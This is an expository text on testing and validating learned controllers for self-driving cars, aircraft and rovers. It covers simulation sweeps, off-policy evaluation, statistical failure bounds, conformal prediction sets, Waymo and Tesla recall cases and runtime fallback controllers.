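Suppose two networks make steering errors of the same size on recorded images, each enough to push the car 1 cm sideways per step. One network's errors alternate between left and right, while the other's always go left. Apart from these errors, both networks reduce the car's distance from the lane's centre by 2% at each step. The first car stays within 1 cm of the centre, and the second drifts towards 50 cm. An open-loop test, which compares the networks' steering angles with the driver's on recorded images, gives both the same score. A closed-loop test, in which each network steers the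 car, reveals the difference within a few seconds.

### Sweeps and searches in simulation

Closed-loop tests usually start in a simulator. In a sweep, developers run the controller under a range of conditions. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, describes a sweep of a system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a simple fixed rule turns these estimates into rudder commands.

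The training images showed the runway at 9 a.m. A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centre line. The success rate was high between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. and lower earlier in the morning, when the images were darker. After 1 p.m. it fell sharply, because the wing cast a shadow on the runway. If a list of operating conditions had "clear daylight" as a single entry, the 9 a.m. images would have been enough to mark it as covered, despite the failures after 1 p.m.

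He and colleagues also varied the camera's brightness and contrast. In most of the failed runs, the aircraft veered left and ended up in the grass. In one, the aircraft never moved because the engine had run out of fuel, so developers should look at each failure before blaming the network. In another sweep, a small black square imitated dirt on the lens. It made little difference in most positions, but greatly increased the steering error when it was near the horizon or the front wheel.

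Sweeping many conditions at once takes too many runs, so developers often let a program choose the tests. The tool that He and colleagues used fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks new tests near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. If one condition has a single boundary, repeatedly halving the interval locates it to within 1% of the range in seven runs, while an even grid needs about 100. But a search that halves the interval between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. would find only the afternoon failure, because it would never test the early morning.

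In falsification, an optimiser searches directly for failures by adjusting inputs such as wind and other cars' speeds to minimise a safety margin, such as the distance to the lane marking. Sheikhi and Bak point out in *Coverage Explorer* (2023) that this search can get stuck in a local minimum. For example, it may find a windy bend where the car comes within 30 cm of the marking and every small change to the inputs increases the distance, and so miss a wet bend where the car would cross the line.

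Sheikhi and Bak instead steer the tests towards states unlike those already visited. Each visited state adds a bell curve with an area of one to their score, and overlapping areas count only once. Two states at 20 and 60 on a scale of 100 give a score of 2.0, and a third at 25 raises it to only 2.595. They say this testing explores the entire state space, which seems too optimistic for systems with many variables. The user also chooses which quantities the score includes, so tests can spread evenly over position and speed without ever changing tyre grip. Their advice to combine both kinds of search is sensible.

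### What the simulator leaves out

He and colleagues found the afternoon failure because their flight simulator, X-Plane, draws shadows. The training images also came from X-Plane, so any difference between its images and a real camera's is missing from both training and testing, and no sweep in X-Plane can reveal it.

Running more simulations does not reveal failures caused by conditions that the simulator omits. Suppose 0.5% of real drives include aquaplaning, the controller fails in all of them, and the simulator does not model aquaplaning. The simulated failure rate will then be 0.5 percentage points too low, however many simulations are run.

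A simulator fitted to a driving log has the same gaps as the log. If nobody in the log drove fast on ice, the simulator extrapolates the car's behaviour in those conditions, and a controller trained on the same log may look safe in simulation because both are wrong in the same way. Comparing the simulator with a real vehicle can expose errors, as it did with the tyre forces in the J-turn study, but only in the conditions tested.

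### Estimating performance from old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses real data without putting the new controller on the road. It estimates how well that controller would perform from records of other drivers. The basic method gives each recorded run the weight

W = π(a₀|s₀)/β(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × …,

where π is the new controller's probability of taking each recorded action and β is the recorded drivers' probability. The estimate is the average of each run's weight times its total reward. The plant's own probabilities are the same for both and cancel, so the method needs no model of the plant.

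Suppose drivers brake before a certain bend in 20% of approaches, and the new controller always brakes. Approaches with braking get a weight of 5 and the rest get 0. If 200 of 1,000 recorded approaches include braking, and the car stayed in its lane in 190 of those, the new controller's estimated success rate is 5 × 190/1,000 = 95%.

The method becomes unreliable when a drive has ten such bends. If the drivers decide independently each time, they brake at all ten in about one drive out of 9.8 million, so each such drive gets a weight of 9.8 million. A log of 1,000 drives will almost certainly contain none, which makes the estimated success rate zero. If the log contains one such drive and it was successful, the estimate is about 980,000%. The estimates would average out to the correct rate over many such logs, but a developer has only one log.

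Small differences between the drivers and the new controller also compound over a run. Suppose there are two possible actions at each step, which the drivers choose equally often and the new controller chooses 60% and 40% of the time. The density ratio at a single step is then at most 1.2. After 100 steps, 10,000 recorded runs are about as informative as 200 equally weighted ones. After 200 steps, or ten seconds of driving, they are about as informative as four.

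No recorded run can represent a run in which the new controller takes an action that no driver ever took. If 30% of the controller's runs include such an action, those runs add nothing to the estimated crash rate, which amounts to assuming that none of them crash. The weights then average about 0.7 instead of 1, which is a warning sign, although the average can also differ from 1 by chance when the weights are very uneven.

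Several corrections reduce the random error but introduce other errors:

- Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimated success rate between 0 and 100%, but if one run has nearly all the weight, the estimate is just that run's result.
- Capping the weights undercounts the runs that most resemble the new controller.
- Learning the controller's expected reward, Q, avoids the weights but relies on extrapolation for rare actions.
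- Doubly robust methods add a weighted correction to a learned Q. They are right on average if either the weights or the learned Q is right, but for an untried action there are no records with which to correct Q.

Developers also have to estimate how likely human drivers were to take each recorded action. If drivers brake early on wet roads and the log does not record wetness, the weights based on these estimates will be wrong even for common actions. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for comparing a controller with a slightly modified version of itself, when the log includes the probability of each action.

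### No failures in a thousand trials

A test without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit is therefore about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the real rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.47%.

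A 0.3% failure rate is high for a large service. The robotaxi company Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). At that rate, it would have 1,500 failures a week. Showing that the rate is at most one failure a week would take 1.5 million trips without a failure.

The trials must be independent. Suppose developers start a simulated car from 50 positions, 20 times each, and the result depends only on the starting position. They then have 50 independent trials instead of 1,000, and if none fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 5.8%. Testing several versions and choosing one that passes also weakens the evidence. If 20 versions of a controller each fail in 0.3% of trials, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 1,000 trials without a failure.

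### Situations that have not occurred yet

Developers can also estimate how often a controller will meet types of situation that are missing from its data. The estimated probability that the next observation is of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If developers sort 10,000 segments of driving into types and 40 types occur only once, an estimated 0.4% of future driving will be of a type missing from the log.

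The reasoning is to set aside one segment at a time. A segment's type is missing from the other 9,999 only if that segment is the only example of its type, which is true for 40 of the 10,000 segments. The estimate also has random error. If another 30 types occurred exactly twice, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points.

The 0.4% is a share of driving that could consist of one type or hundreds, and the controller might handle all of them well. The estimate also depends on how finely developers divide driving into types. It is 100% if they describe segments in so much detail that each one is unique, and probably zero if the only types are "motorway" and "other road". Splitting one event into several segments lowers the estimate, because a horse on the road that spans three segments no longer counts as a type seen once.

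Both the 3/n rule and the Good–Turing estimate require test conditions drawn from the same distribution as the conditions in use. A thousand successful trials on dry roads put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate on dry roads, but no bound on the rate on wet roads. A falsification search deliberately selects tests to find rare failures, so the share of those tests that fail is a poor estimate of the failure rate in use.

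### Prediction sets under a new controller

Changing only the controller can invalidate a statistical guarantee. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, using methods that predict a set of states meant to contain the plant's future path. An engineer can check whether such a set touches an obstacle. They use "coverage" to mean how often the set contains the real path, not how much of the operating domain the data include.

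CDDR fits a linear model to one group of recorded runs and calibrates it on a second. For each calibration run, it predicts the path from the starting state and the inputs, then records the largest prediction error, measured in standard deviations. With 100 calibration runs, the second largest of these errors becomes the margin. The final set is everything the model predicts for the allowed starting states and inputs, widened by this margin. With 95% confidence, it contains at least 95% of new runs of the same kind. The method needs at least 59 calibration runs because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 5%, the same calculation as in the 3/n rule.

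Huang and colleagues compared CDDR with two methods that calibrate on the states themselves. One scales a box around the average recorded state until it contains enough of the calibration runs. The other measures how far the recorded states stray outside the region the model predicts. The plant was a simulated linear system with five state variables, and each run lasted five steps. The table shows the percentage of test runs that stayed inside the sets throughout, averaged over 20 calibrations.

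| Test runs | CDDR | Distance from predicted region | Box around recorded states |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same kind as the calibration runs | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| New starting states | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| New controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| New starting states and controller | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

In the last row, each run started in a corner of the allowed region, and the controller applied a constant input at one end of its range. The calibration runs had random starts and inputs, so they mostly stayed away from the edges. A box fitted to them excludes most runs that move toward an edge. The method based on the predicted region also fails often, because its calibration runs seldom came near the region's boundary and needed only a small margin there.

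CDDR's margin depends on prediction errors, which come from random noise in the plant and from error in the fitted model. The noise is the same whichever controller chooses the inputs. The model error depends on the states and inputs, but it was small here. For the lane-keeping car, a band around the positions of careful drivers may not contain the path of a controller that keeps further left. But a model that predicts the car's next position from its current position and steering angle could be equally accurate for the drivers and the controller.

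CDDR's sets had about six times the volume of the others, or about 1.4 times the width in each of the five dimensions. But size alone does not explain the result. Even in the last row, 97.9% of the runs had prediction errors within the calibrated margin.

The method still requires new starting states and inputs to stay within the declared ranges, and the noise to keep the same distribution. A wet road would change the plant itself, so calibration on dry roads would not carry over. For a new controller, the formal guarantee also needs a larger margin to allow for model error, and Huang and colleagues leave estimating that error from data to future work. They also tested a nonlinear plant, but it had no control input, so they could not test a change of controller on it.

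### Failures after release

Documents from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe three road conditions that automated vehicles handled wrongly after release. None of these documents attributes the failures to training data.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down, but kept driving. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The report's field for the cause is blank. Since the car had detected the water, testing whether its vision system could recognise floods might not have revealed the problem, but a closed-loop test at 40 mph could have.

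The second case concerns construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The report says the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It, too, leaves the cause field blank.

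These 13 events happened on only three days. All the cars ran the same kind of driving system, so one construction site could cause several of them to fail, and their trips were not independent trials. A test fleet that did not pass those sites on those days could have made a great many trips without a failure.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June. In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The June update may not have covered every kind of closure.

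The third case is an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system that a driver must supervise. The system is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla judged that a later update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

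Tesla also reported "data and labeling limitations", but these concerned its crash records, not the data that trained the system. NHTSA believes the limitations may have led to under-reporting. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) which conditions of reduced visibility its system cannot recognise.

### Restricting use, adding a fallback or collecting data

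The fastest response to a known gap is to narrow the conditions in which the controller may operate. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo stopped its cars from operating at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It did this using weather information and map changes, so the restriction did not depend on how a car responded to the water.

Failures after deployment can interrupt service. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that Waymo's service in San Antonio, where the incident happened, was still suspended more than three weeks later. After the construction-zone events, Waymo restricted freeway driving from 19 May and began to resume it on 25 June.

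A runtime alarm that switches to a simpler fallback controller restricts the system only when necessary. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) tested this arrangement on a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A neural network normally drives the rover. Before each action, a separate program predicts the next state and switches to the fallback if the rover could no longer brake in time.

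At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to stop. The program adds a safety distance of 0.2 m, plus 0.01 m for blind spots between sensors, so the fallback takes over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 m. This rule does not depend on the network's training data, but it does depend on the assumed braking force. On a floor where the brakes are half as effective, the rover would need 0.4 m to stop, which uses up the entire safety distance.

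The alarm went off in 456 of 10,000 runs. In those runs, the fallback was in control for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds. The fallback stops the rover, turns it in a safe direction and moves it on until the network can take over again. The delay rarely matters for a rover, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. In a second experiment, on an artificial pancreas, the fallback could only switch off the insulin pump. It could not undo an overdose, so the alarm had to go off while stopping the insulin was still enough to prevent one.

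An alarm can also use a model's uncertainty. In *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, Antonakis and Kraïem trained a model of an aircraft on 362 seconds of simulated flight. Their system predicts the next four seconds and adjusts the pilot's commands if the model's uncertainty would rise far above its level on the training data. In three aggressive test flights, it kept the angle between the wing and the oncoming air below 15°, compared with up to 50° without protection. In a gentle flight, it hardly changed the pilot's commands.

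The system avoided stalls even though the recorded flights included some, with angles above 100°. It may have done so because the model could not predict them well. Antonakis and Kraïem tested only four flights, all in simulation, and left a formal proof of stability to future work. Like ensembles, such a system fails if the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction. It can also interrupt too often, as the ensembles' false alarms in the reactor study showed.

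Of these responses, only collecting data can improve the controller, and the effort required depends on which data developers collect. While the fallback drove the rover, Phan and colleagues continued to train the network on simulated results of the actions the network would have taken. They then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, ending a run when the alarm condition occurred.

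| Further training updates | Runs ended by alarm | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Continuing the original training with three million more samples helped less than these 71,000 updates. The new data came from situations the rover met in operation and included the actions that had triggered the alarm. However, the first training and the tests used the same arrangement of obstacles, so the table does not show how much the extra training would help in a new place.

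Unsafe actions were useful training examples as long as they carried a penalty. In an experiment with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced every unsafe action in the training data with a safe one, and the resulting networks output an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs. Networks trained on the unsafe actions, each marked with a large negative reward, never output an unsafe action.

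A network retrained on new data also needs new tests, because it can behave differently in conditions that the old one handled well. Earlier trials no longer count towards the 3/n limit on the failure rate, so supporting a limit of 0.3% again takes another 1,000 trials without a failure.
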